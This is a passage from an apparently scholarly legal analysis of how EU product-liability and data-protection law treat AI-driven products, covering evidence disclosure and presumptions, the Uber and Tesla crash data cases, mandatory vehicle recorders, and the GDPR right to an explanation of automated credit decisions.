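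The withdrawn proposal offered disclosure only for high-risk AI systems, but article 9 applies to every product. Article 9 is narrower in other ways, because it gives no right to evidence before a lawsuit, imposes no duty to preserve evidence, and covers only evidence held by the defendant. Somebody else often holds the records of an accident. The cleaning company may have the robot's log, and a hospital may have a surgical robot's. If the victim sues only the manufacturer, she needs national law to obtain those records.

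Article 9(6), the most unusual provision, allows a court to require a party to present its evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner", if the cost and effort are proportionate. Under recital 42, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. In the pram case, a judge could order the supplier to turn a few million lines of log data into a timeline that shows when the camera captured the pram, what score the software gave it and what the motors did.

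This is a right to a readable record but not to an explanation. A supplier ordered to compile existing data would not have to replay the collision with the old threshold, retrain the model or find out why the pram scored only 0.62. A court might obtain those tests by appointing an expert under national procedure. The expert would benefit most from disclosure of the trained model itself, which article 9 does not exclude, although the supplier would certainly call it a trade secret.

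Defendants can use disclosure too. A manufacturer that shows why it needs the evidence can ask the family for the video a bystander took of the pram rolling, if they have it.

### Article 10: when the court presumes a defect or a cause

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but then lists several rebuttable presumptions in her favour.

A court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as article 9(1) requires. So if a supplier refuses to hand over its pram tests, the court presumes a defect and does not merely infer that the tests went badly. But the presumption covers only the duty to disclose, not the separate rule on understandable presentation. On a literal reading, a company that delivers a hard disk full of unlabelled numbers has disclosed its evidence, so the presumption does not automatically apply. The judge can order a clearer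 version, and the state of the evidence can also help the claimant under article 10(4).

The court also presumes a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. According to recital 46, the presumption covers products that lack a recorder required by law. The court then presumes that the product was defective, whereas the Expert Group had wanted a missing log to count against the defendant only on the points that the log would have proved.

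Causation is a separate question. Under article 10(3), the court presumes a causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from that defect. A broken wrist does not typically result from a missing recorder. If the court presumes only that the robot was defective in some unspecified way, it cannot judge whether the injury is typical of the defect. The victim's lawyer should therefore name a defect that typically leads to collisions, for instance that the robot does not slow down near people, and ask the court to presume that one.

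Courts also presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions. The legislature's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A street-cleaning robot that drives into a stationary pram would probably qualify, and if it did, the family would need a photograph and a witness rather than an expert. The malfunction is less obvious if the pram may have been rolling. The provision does not help when a machine makes a mistake that careful people also make, such as misreading an X-ray.

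Under article 10(4), the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions are met after disclosure of evidence. First, the claimant must face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the link, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. Second, she must show that the defect or the link is likely.

Recital 48 explains what this means for AI. It lists machine learning as an example of complex technology, and it treats a causal link as complex if proving it would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that the proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove the difficulty. In particular, she need not explain the system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. Without this rule, she would need an expert on neural networks just to qualify for the presumption.

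The directive doesn't define "likely", but the recital contrasts it with the usual standard of proof, which often requires a high degree of probability. The provision makes a large difference in Germany, where a claimant with a 60% case would ordinarily lose and could now win. It changes little in Ireland, where 60% was always enough, unless judges accept something below 50%. The article could therefore bring Irish and German results closer together, which is one aim of EU legislation, but it would do so by helping claimants much more in some countries than in others.

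The defendant can deny that the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the claim, and a clear record of the system's decisions would be its best argument. It can also rebut the presumption, but then it has to prove what the system did, which the claimant could not do.

### The pacemakers and the vaccine

Under the old directive, the Court of Justice had already allowed judges to infer a defect without examining the product that caused the harm, or infer a cause that science could not confirm. Two rulings are especially relevant to AI.

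In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a manufacturer found that a seal in some of its pacemakers could decay, so that the battery might run down without warning. It advised doctors to consider replacing them. Two patients had new pacemakers fitted, and a German health insurer sued for the cost of the operations. Nobody had examined the two old pacemakers before they were destroyed, so nobody could prove that they had been faulty. The Court held that patients are entitled to expect an especially high degree of safety from a device that keeps them alive, and that if products of the same group or production series have a potential defect, a judge may treat every one of them as defective.

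*Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) concerned a Frenchman who developed the first symptoms of multiple sclerosis about a month after his third dose of a hepatitis B vaccine, and who later died. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease. His family relied on the timing, the absence of any history of the disease in him or his relatives, and the number of similar reports. The Court allowed national judges to infer both defect and causation from such evidence if it was serious, specific and consistent, but they could not treat a fixed list of such facts as always sufficient, because that would undermine the rule that the claimant bears the burden of proof.

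The engineers in *Boston Scientific* understood the fault and only lacked proof that these two pacemakers had it. In *Sanofi Pasteur* nobody knew whether the vaccine could cause the disease, let alone how. An opaque AI system resembles the vaccine in that nobody may be able to describe the mechanism, but as with the pacemakers, the manufacturer has sold many copies.

The pacemaker ruling should work better for software than for hardware, because robots that run the same version of the same model have identical parameters, while pacemakers from one series may differ. If a court in Lyon has found that version defective, a family in Dresden whose robot ran it has a strong argument that theirs was defective too, and the main evidence they need is the version number. The argument is weaker for a robot that has learned on its own in somebody's home, since the manufacturer can say that it no longer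 belongs to the series.

Recital 30 of the new directive adopts *Boston Scientific*, with a small change in wording that may matter. The Court required only a potential defect in the series, while the recital refers to a product "already proven to be defective". Manufacturers will rely on that wording when they have recalled a robot as a precaution. Under another recital, a recall is evidence that the court should consider but does not by itself create a presumption.

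*Sanofi Pasteur* permits judges to draw an inference, whereas article 10(4) obliges them to if its conditions are met. The fixed triggers for a presumption in the rest of article 10 look like the kind of rule that the Court refused to let national law introduce, but the EU legislature was free to put them in the directive itself. Member states may not add others. Where no presumption applies, a judge can probably still reason from circumstantial evidence, as the French courts did.

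### A surgical robot, with and without a record

Suppose a surgical robot has an AI assistant that smooths the surgeon's hand movements and corrects them near delicate tissue. During a gallbladder operation, the instrument cuts the patient's bile duct. She needs a second operation and loses €50,000 in all. Surgeons without robots sometimes cut the bile duct too, so the injury is not an obvious malfunction. (All figures in this example are invented.)

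In one version of the case, the robot records the position of the surgeon's hand, the assistant's correction and the position of the instrument a hundred times a second. The manufacturer has a copy of the data, and the court orders it to present the relevant ten seconds as a chart. The chart shows that the duct was 4 millimetres from the tip of the instrument, that the surgeon moved 2 millimetres towards it and that the assistant added 5. Without the correction, the tip would have stopped 2 millimetres short. The patient can therefore prove a defect and causation under the ordinary rules, without a presumption or an explanation of why the neural network added the 5 millimetres.

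The chart might instead show that the surgeon moved 7 millimetres and the assistant added nothing. The patient's claim against the manufacturer would then very probably fail, unless people are entitled to expect such an assistant to hold the instrument back. But she would have good evidence for a claim against the hospital.

In the other version, the robot stores only its running time and error codes. The manufacturer has not refused to disclose a fuller record, because none exists. The missing record itself leads to a presumption of defect only if a law required it. The AI Act's logging duty does not apply to AI in regulated products, which probably include surgical robots, until 2 August 2028. For a robot sold in 2027, the patient would have to find a logging duty in another safety rule or rely on article 10(4).

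She argues that she cannot prove what the assistant did because it is a neural network and left no trace. To show that it is likely to blame, she uses the manufacturer's own statistics, which the court has ordered it to disclose. With the assistant switched off, surgeons using this robot cut the bile duct in 4 of every 1,000 operations. With the assistant on, they do so in 10. If the operations are otherwise comparable, the assistant accounts for 6 of the 10 injuries:

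(10 − 4) / 10 = 60%

That should be enough to meet the "likely" standard. The figures also suggest a defect, unless the assistant prevents something worse, such as fatal bleeding. The manufacturer will answer that surgeons switch the assistant on for difficult patients, which would inflate the second figure. If the court rejects that argument, it presumes both points, and the manufacturer has to prove that the assistant behaved properly in this operation, which it can hardly do without a record.

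It is harder to conclude that the manufacturer should have installed a recorder when we consider a hundred such cases instead of one. Suppose that courts treat any probability above 50% as likely and that each patient has lost €50,000.

| Injuries that the assistant really caused | Without a record | With a readable record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 of 100 | All 100 patients win; the manufacturer pays €5 million | 60 win; it pays €3 million |
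| 30 of 100 | No patient wins; it pays nothing | 30 win; it pays €1.5 million |

If the assistant causes most of the injuries, keeping a record saves the manufacturer €2 million, which it would otherwise pay for the surgeons' mistakes. If the assistant causes fewer than half, for example 30%, a patient without a record can show only a 30% probability that it caused her injury, so the manufacturer is better off keeping none. Article 10(4) therefore rewards the makers of worse robots for keeping good records, and may tempt the makers of better ones to keep none. This is a weakness of a rule based on a threshold. Only a legal duty to record, with a presumption against anyone who breaks it, removes the temptation. That duty should have applied to surgical robots from the same day as the new directive.

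A record helps patients harmed by the robot in the second row, but hardly helps them in the first, where they would have won anyway. For patients harmed by a surgeon's mistake, the record defeats an undeserved claim against the manufacturer in the first row, but provides evidence against the hospital in both.

An explanation of the network's output adds little for the patient in any of these versions, but it is more useful to the manufacturer. Once the court has presumed that the assistant caused the injury, a reliable account of how it reaches its corrections could help to show that it would never have added 5 millimetres in this situation. The account would have to meet the standard national law sets for disproving a presumption, and a chart of feature attributions is unlikely to do that. The manufacturer may also want an explanation to support a later claim against the firm that trained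 the network. But if that firm was small and the contract waived the right to recover from it, as article 12 permits, the manufacturer bears the loss itself.

### Germany on time, Austria late

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. They have little freedom over its content, because article 3 forbids stricter or more lenient rules except where the directive allows them.

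Germany met the deadline. In February, the government sent parliament a bill for a completely new Product Liability Act (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Bundestag scheduled the final vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the governing coalition welcomed the bill's adoption in a press release the same week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Act appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky.

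German industry objected most to the rules on evidence. In a statement in the Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut* (2026), a collection of submissions to the legal affairs committee, the chambers of commerce called for procedural fairness in the disclosure provisions, sections 19 and 20 of the bill. The industry federation BDI (2026) wanted courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and to protect trade secrets better. It warned of abusive lawsuits and objected to the removal of upper limits on liability, although the directive forbids such limits. The request for a narrow interpretation is more realistic, because the rules rely heavily on words such as "plausible", "proportionate" and "likely", which German judges will have to apply before the Court of Justice has interpreted them.

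Austria was late to implement the directive. Its justice ministry's draft for a new Product Liability Act reached parliament on 23 October 2026, and the public consultation ended on 12 November. According to Januschewsky, the government had still not introduced a bill by 4 December. Under the draft, the Act would take effect on 9 December and cover products released after 8 December, but it was unclear whether parliament would pass it in time. Januschewsky advises software makers to behave as if the new law were already in force.

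That is sound advice for a manufacturer, but an injured person cannot rely on it. An EU directive binds member states, and a victim cannot invoke it directly against a private company. Austrian judges must interpret their existing Act of 1988 in line with the directive as far as its wording permits. That may be enough to bring in software, but it is hardly enough to create a presumption that the Act does not contain. Suppose Austria's new Act comes late and does not cover earlier accidents, and in the meantime the same new model of surgical robot causes the same injury to a patient in Munich and a patient in Salzburg. The Munich court may have to presume a fact that the Salzburg patient still has to prove. She could bring a second lawsuit to try to recover her loss from the Austrian state for passing the law too late.

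## Crashes of automated cars: when the recorded data decided the case

The patient in Munich may have no record of what her surgical robot did. Cars usually keep a much better record, because many have cameras, radar and a data connection to the manufacturer. Investigators have read car logs for years, so crashes show what inspecting them achieves in practice.

Three cases are especially useful: a death in Arizona in 2018, a Dutch laboratory's decoding of Tesla's data in 2021, and a lawsuit against Tesla that reached a Florida jury in 2025. Two are American, so they don't bind any European court. Their lessons about evidence still apply in Europe, since a radar reading proves the same thing there, but the American rules on who must prove what, how much a partly responsible manufacturer owes, and whether a court may punish it don't.

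### Tempe, 2018: the last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

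| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path or action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
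| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The employee takes the steering wheel |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change, the software treated the woman crossing the road as a new object with no history of movement. Its designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

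Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the employee to deal with real emergencies, but no alert sounded when the delay began. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up only one second before it.

When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 70 km/h. By a rough calculation from the report's figures, full braking on that road would have stopped it in about 21 metres, plus a few metres while the brakes took hold, so it would have hit her at low speed, if at all. It hit her at 63 km/h. Uber had limited automated braking to about three quarters of what the road allowed, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to soften a collision.

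The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the accident with this system on, in 20 versions that varied the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. This simulation applies the "but for" test, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in a good result.

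The data showed that Uber's software was driving, that it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and that the employee was looking elsewhere, but not whether Uber had been careless. Volvo and Uber had thought their two systems were incompatible, partly because the radars used the same frequencies, and a test car with a human supervisor may not need to be as safe as a finished product. To judge Uber's conduct, the NTSB examined the company's training, supervision and risk assessment. It named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors.

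No court weighed these findings in a claim for damages. Uber settled with the woman's family within two weeks, and US law bars using any part of an NTSB report in such a lawsuit.

The software failed to predict the woman's path because a rule erased her earlier positions. The investigators could explain this failure because programmers had written the rule. The data do not show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle and, 1.6 seconds later, as a bicycle. Nobody needed to know this to find a serious flaw in the design, because such software cannot always identify an object with certainty, and a safe car has to avoid the object anyway.

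### The Netherlands, 2021: reading the data without the manufacturer

Uber gave the investigators comprehensive data and a playback of the crash. An injured person's lawyer can't count on that much help, and a log in a secret format is of little use without such help.

In October 2021 the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, announced that it had decoded the driving data stored in Tesla cars. The data include speed, steering angle, braking and accelerator position (Cyprus Mail, 2021). They also cover the operation of Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and keeps its distance from other cars but requires the driver to watch the road. Depending on how the owner uses the car, the data can stay in it for more than a year.

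The work began after a Tesla using adaptive cruise control hit the car in front. According to The Drive's *Dutch Forensic Lab Hacks a Tesla, Finds Crash Data Automaker Didn't Share*, the laboratory found more data than Tesla had been sharing. ETSC's *Dutch data extraction breakthrough could lead to better road crash investigations* (2021) acknowledges that Tesla had cooperated with official investigators before, but those investigators had depended on what the company chose to hand over. Carey (2021) wrote in *Tesla's secretive Autopilot data cracked by Dutch forensic scientists* that the laboratory made its results public for accident analysts around the world.

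This breakthrough gave access to the recorded data but did not explain the system's behaviour. In a rear-end collision, such data can show whether the assistance system was on and when the driver braked. If the driver braked promptly and still hit the car in front, the gap was probably too small. A court would then have to decide whether the driver should have noticed this and increased the gap or whether a system that follows so closely is defective, which more data from the same car would not settle.

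### Florida, 2025: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator to go at 100 km/h, above Autopilot's maximum of 72 km/h on that road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

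After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how long the claimants took to get this file. They first asked for the data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers under the car's identification numbers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the claimants obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole file and found that Tesla had received it after the crash. Tesla admitted this but called its failure to find the file an honest mistake.

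FlowingData (2025) quotes a Washington Post report that a hacker known as greentheonly, working for the claimants, found the key data within minutes. Most of the delay in the case came from disputes over whether the data existed and who had them.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records many facts that were then beyond dispute. While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked SUV and a pedestrian. It did not warn him of these or apply its emergency brakes. About 66 seconds before the crash, he had received a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, and the car gave no cause for this.

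The claimants also said that the radar had detected the SUV from more than 107 metres away. At McGee's speed, that left almost four seconds, enough for hard braking to stop the car. But a car's software does not necessarily brake for every object the car detects. Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to overturn the verdict that the emergency braking was designed only for objects in the car's lane, and that no car in the world in 2019 would have braked automatically for this SUV.

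The claimants argued that this limit was one of three design defects. They also objected that Autopilot worked on a country road, although the manual said it was only for highways and similar roads, and that it checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel instead of a camera. The car's data supported the complaint about attention. In three months, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against McGee for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and continue using Autopilot.

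Tesla replied that McGee had ignored one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds. A log can show how many alerts a driver received, but not whether an on-screen message is enough warning for someone who has ignored many others.

Causation was even harder to prove from the data. Mary Cummings, one of the claimants' experts, conceded that nobody could know for certain whether McGee would still have reached for his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. An engineer can rerun a car's software with different settings, but that would not show what McGee would have done.

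### The verdict and the missing file

In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. This was the first Autopilot trial with a victim outside the car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In an earlier trial, the jury cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking.

The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reported, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, for a total of about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).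 Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla in July, and the appeal was still pending in August.

The recovered data clearly helped the claimants, but Tesla's failure to produce the data may have helped them just as much. The claimants' lawyers told the jury that Tesla had hidden the data because it knew it was guilty. Tesla objects that the judge had already found no bad faith and no harm to the claimants' case. It also quotes Cummings telling the press that she thought the punitive damages were due to a cover-up. The jury's reasoning is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the award depended on the recorded data.

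A European court would probably have handled several of these points differently. Punitive damages are rare in Europe and play no part in EU product liability. But if Tesla had been liable under either Product Liability Directive, it would have owed the victims their full loss instead of 33% of it. On the jury's figures, that would have been $129 million instead of $42.6 million, though European courts usually award far less for grief and pain.

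American courts usually reserve their harshest sanctions for parties that withhold evidence wilfully or in bad faith. The new directive does not require either for a court to presume a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence. A company that honestly could not find a file on its own servers might therefore have to prove that its car was safe.

Recorded data can also contradict the person who blames the machine. In June 2026, the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that had crashed into her home in Katy, Texas. The driver said Autopilot was on (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). That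 undermines a claim that Autopilot drove into the house by itself. The family could still argue that a car able to detect a house should not accelerate into it.

### What European cars must record

Parliament's call for robot recorders in 2017 had no legal force, but European cars now have to record some data under separate rules.

| Rule | Vehicles | Stored data | Who may have the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
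| EU Regulation 2019/2144 | All new cars since July 2024 | Speed, braking and the state of safety systems just before, during and after a collision | National authorities, for accident research and analysis |
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars with an approved system that keeps them in their lane without constant supervision | When the system goes on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre | Depends on national law |
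| German Road Traffic Act, section 63a | Cars with highly or fully automated driving | Time and place of each change of control, request to take over or technical fault | Traffic authorities, and people who need the data for a claim after an accident |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1g | Vehicles that need no driver | Among other things, speed, software version, weather and commands from outside | The federal motor transport authority, and people who need the data for a claim after an accident |

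The compulsory event recorder in the first row covers about five seconds before a collision. It would have missed the first detection of the woman in Tempe and the message about the cruise control in Florida. To protect drivers' privacy, it must not store anything that identifies the individual car or its owner. The regulation mentions accident research but not claims for damages, so an injured person has to rely on national rules of evidence to get the data.

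The recorder required by UN Regulation 157 shows who was driving, but its timestamps may be off by a second. It might show that the Uber employee took control before the impact, but not that she did so only 0.02 seconds before. A manufacturer could then say, accurately but misleadingly, that a human was driving when the car hit the woman.

Neither this regulation nor section 63a covers driver assistance such as Autopilot, because the driver is supposed to stay in charge throughout. After a crash like McGee's in Germany, the only compulsory record would be the few seconds in the event recorder. Anything more would have to come from the manufacturer's own data, through a court order or with help from a laboratory like the Dutch one. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also let users of a connected product obtain data it generates. This helps the car's owner but not an injured pedestrian,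 who is not a user of the car.

Germany has the clearest rule on access. Under section 63a, the car's keeper must arrange for an injured person to receive the stored data if she needs them for her claim. The data are normally deleted after six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. Even three years can be too short, because someone injured in February 2027 can usually sue until the end of 2030, but the data may be deleted in February 2030.

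None of these rules expressly requires a list of the objects the car detected, although such a list was the most revealing evidence in both Tempe and Florida. The legislatures mainly wanted to know whether a human or the system was driving. Knowing that is often enough to show whose conduct to examine, but not what went wrong.

### Why the victim can often do without the data

Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian in Munich and causes her €300,000 in losses. EU law requires the car to have liability insurance and lets her claim directly from the insurer. Because the keeper is strictly liable in Germany, the insurer has to pay whether the software failed, the driver ignored a warning or nobody can find out what happened.

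The data matter when the insurer tries to get its €300,000 back from the manufacturer. If the log shows that the driver had taken control ten seconds before the collision, the insurer will probably bear the loss. If the system was driving, the insurer has a reason to investigate further, but it still has to prove a defect, and for that it needs to know what the car detected and how the software responded. It can ask the keeper, its own customer, for the record of who was driving, but usually only the manufacturer has the other data.

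This arrangement is much better for the pedestrian than Florida's. In 2019 Florida did not generally require drivers to insure against injuring other people, so a badly injured victim often had to look for someone other than the driver who could afford to pay. A manufacturer is an obvious choice, but the victim would have to prove a defect.

The German pedestrian may still need the recording if the insurer says she was partly to blame. In a case like Tempe, the insurer would probably argue that she crossed in the dark without looking and try to reduce her compensation. The video and the car's speed would then matter, but how the software classified her would not. When two cars collide, German courts divide the loss between the keepers according to how much each car contributed, so a record of speed and braking can change the result considerably. In countries that require proof of fault for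 some road accidents, as Poland does for collisions, the victim may need to know who was driving before she can claim.

The person in the driver's seat needs the data most. In Germany, the keeper's strict liability does not cover the driver's own injuries. If an automated car leaves the road and hits a tree, the driver has to prove a defect to get compensation from the manufacturer, unless a separate accident policy pays. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate even the person in the driver's seat if the car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible. The injured driver must be able to show that the software was driving, but does not have to explain the software.

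## A refused phone contract: what the law already requires an explanation to contain

When software turns someone down for a loan, a job or a phone contract, EU data-protection law gives that person a right to an explanation, which accident victims lack. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much a company has to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the question in 2025, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

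### The dispute in Vienna

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not be relied on to pay. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her.

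The agency lost in October 2019. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that she could not understand from this how the score was produced. The city of Vienna had to enforce the judgment, but it decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had given her no more information since the ruling. CK sued again.

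The second court noticed that the score the agency had sent her indicated very good credit standing, while the phone company had received an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The explanation therefore seemed to be false, or to describe a different calculation.

The court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's answer. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

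### What the company has to explain

The CJEU held on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The judges reasoned that the purpose of the right is to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, and that people can't do this properly without knowing the reasons for a decision.

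The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an answer that tells CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like those an expert might use in the pram case. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because most people would not understand it.

A company cannot excuse itself by pointing to the complexity of its system. The European Commission's online guide *AI Act* warns that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. But a company can still change a customer's address in the data, run the model again and report the new score, even if none of its engineers can explain how the model works inside.

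### What the answer reveals and hides

Suppose the agency scores customers from 0 to 100, the phone company accepts anyone with at least 50, and a customer with 41 receives this answer. (The numbers are invented.)

| Change to her data | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41 | Refused |
| No unpaid bill on record | 56 | Accepted |
| Three years at her address instead of eight months | 47 | Refused |
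| A district where more people pay on time | 49 | Refused |
| Man instead of woman | 41 | Refused |

She has never left a bill unpaid. The entry belongs to someone with the same name, and the second row shows that she was refused the contract because of it. The GDPR entitles her to have the entry corrected. If the last row had shown a score of 52, she would have had strong evidence of sex discrimination, which EU law also forbids in the supply of goods and services.

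The table leaves out combinations of changes. If the agency adds up points, she can work out for herself that three years at an address in the other district would have given her 41 + 6 + 8 = 55. If it uses a neural network, the effects may not add up, so the true figure might be 48 or 63. The agency cannot report every combination, and it has little reason to choose the ones that look bad.

She also can't tell why her district lowers her score by eight points. If most of its residents belong to an ethnic minority, her address may be a proxy for ethnic origin. In a 2015 case about electricity meters in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the CJEU accepted that treating a whole district worse can amount to ethnic discrimination, even against a shopkeeper who isn't Roma. The last row doesn't prove that the model treats women fairly either, because the model might give lower scores to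 part-time workers, most of whom are women.

Finally, the answer contains nothing about the quality of the model. She would need the agency's test reports to find out how many people with a score of 41 fail to pay, or whether anyone tested the model before using it.

### Trade secrets and false answers

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data if that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the data protection authority or a court has to weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that wants to keep information secret must hand it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. If the customer needs the information to defend her rights, a judge may give her all or part of it.

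This is a sensible compromise. Under EU law, a trade secret must be valuable because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A scoring formula can easily meet that definition, but the fact that one unpaid bill lowered one customer's score by 15 points probably doesn't. Germany's highest civil court could therefore still protect a credit-scoring formula, as it did in 2014, but a company can no longer refuse to give any explanation because its formula is secret.

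The ruling gives less protection against false explanations. The agency must explain the calculation it "actually" used, including why its result differed from the score it sent CK. But the judges did not give her the list of other people's scores that the expert wanted her to have for checking. Those scores are personal data, so they too go to the authority or the court first. An expert who sees them there could compare men and women with otherwise similar data to find out whether sex really makes no difference. A customer who wants damages should ask for this check, since she can otherwise rely only on the defendant's account of how it treated her.

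### Does an explanation help to win damages?

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation. The CJEU held in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough, so the claimant must prove the breach, her damage and the causal link between them. The company then has to prove that it was not responsible, so she does not have to prove that it was careless.

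The explanation helps the customer with the wrong bill on her record prove much of her claim, but not her loss. Recording someone else's debt under her name breaches the duty to keep data accurate, and the change from 41 to 56 shows that the error caused the refusal. If she has to pay €14 a month for a different contract, she loses €96 over two years, and hardly anyone would sue for that. If the same error leads a bank to refuse her a mortgage and she borrows €200,000 elsewhere at a rate half a percentage point higher, she loses about €1,000 in the first year. She would still have to show that the bank would otherwise have offered her the lower rate, and the evidence for that is in the bank's files.

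If her data were correct and the agency used no forbidden factor, the explanation tells her only that she lawfully failed the test.

The accountant whom recruitment software rejected could benefit more, because the GDPR gives her a way to get the rerun she needed as evidence of age discrimination. She can ask the employer for free how later birth and graduation dates would have changed her score, and she should usually get an answer within a month. However, the CJEU only suggested this kind of answer, so the employer might explain the score another way, and she may need a court to order the comparison.

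The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The CJEU applied this condition to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its ruling on the German credit agency Schufa. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise the phone company could have avoided giving an explanation by saying that it didn't know the reasons, and the agency by saying that it had decided nothing. But if a recruiter really read the accountant's application and formed an independent view, the GDPR does not entitle the accountant to this explanation.

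It is of little use to the family in the pram case. A collision affects a baby, but the robot did not assess any data about the baby. It failed to detect the pram. The family may get more from the GDPR's simpler right to a copy of one's personal data. If the baby or the person minding it is recognisable in the robot's video, they can ask the cleaning company for the recording, which would give them a decision record but not an explanation. The company might blur other people's faces.

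### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to create evidence before anything goes wrong. Its duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope.

| Duty | What it should contain | How long companies keep it | Who receives it |
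| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documents (articles 11 and 18) | Design, training data, test methods and results | Ten years after release | Authorities |
| Automatic logs (articles 12, 19 and 26) | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months | Authorities, on request |
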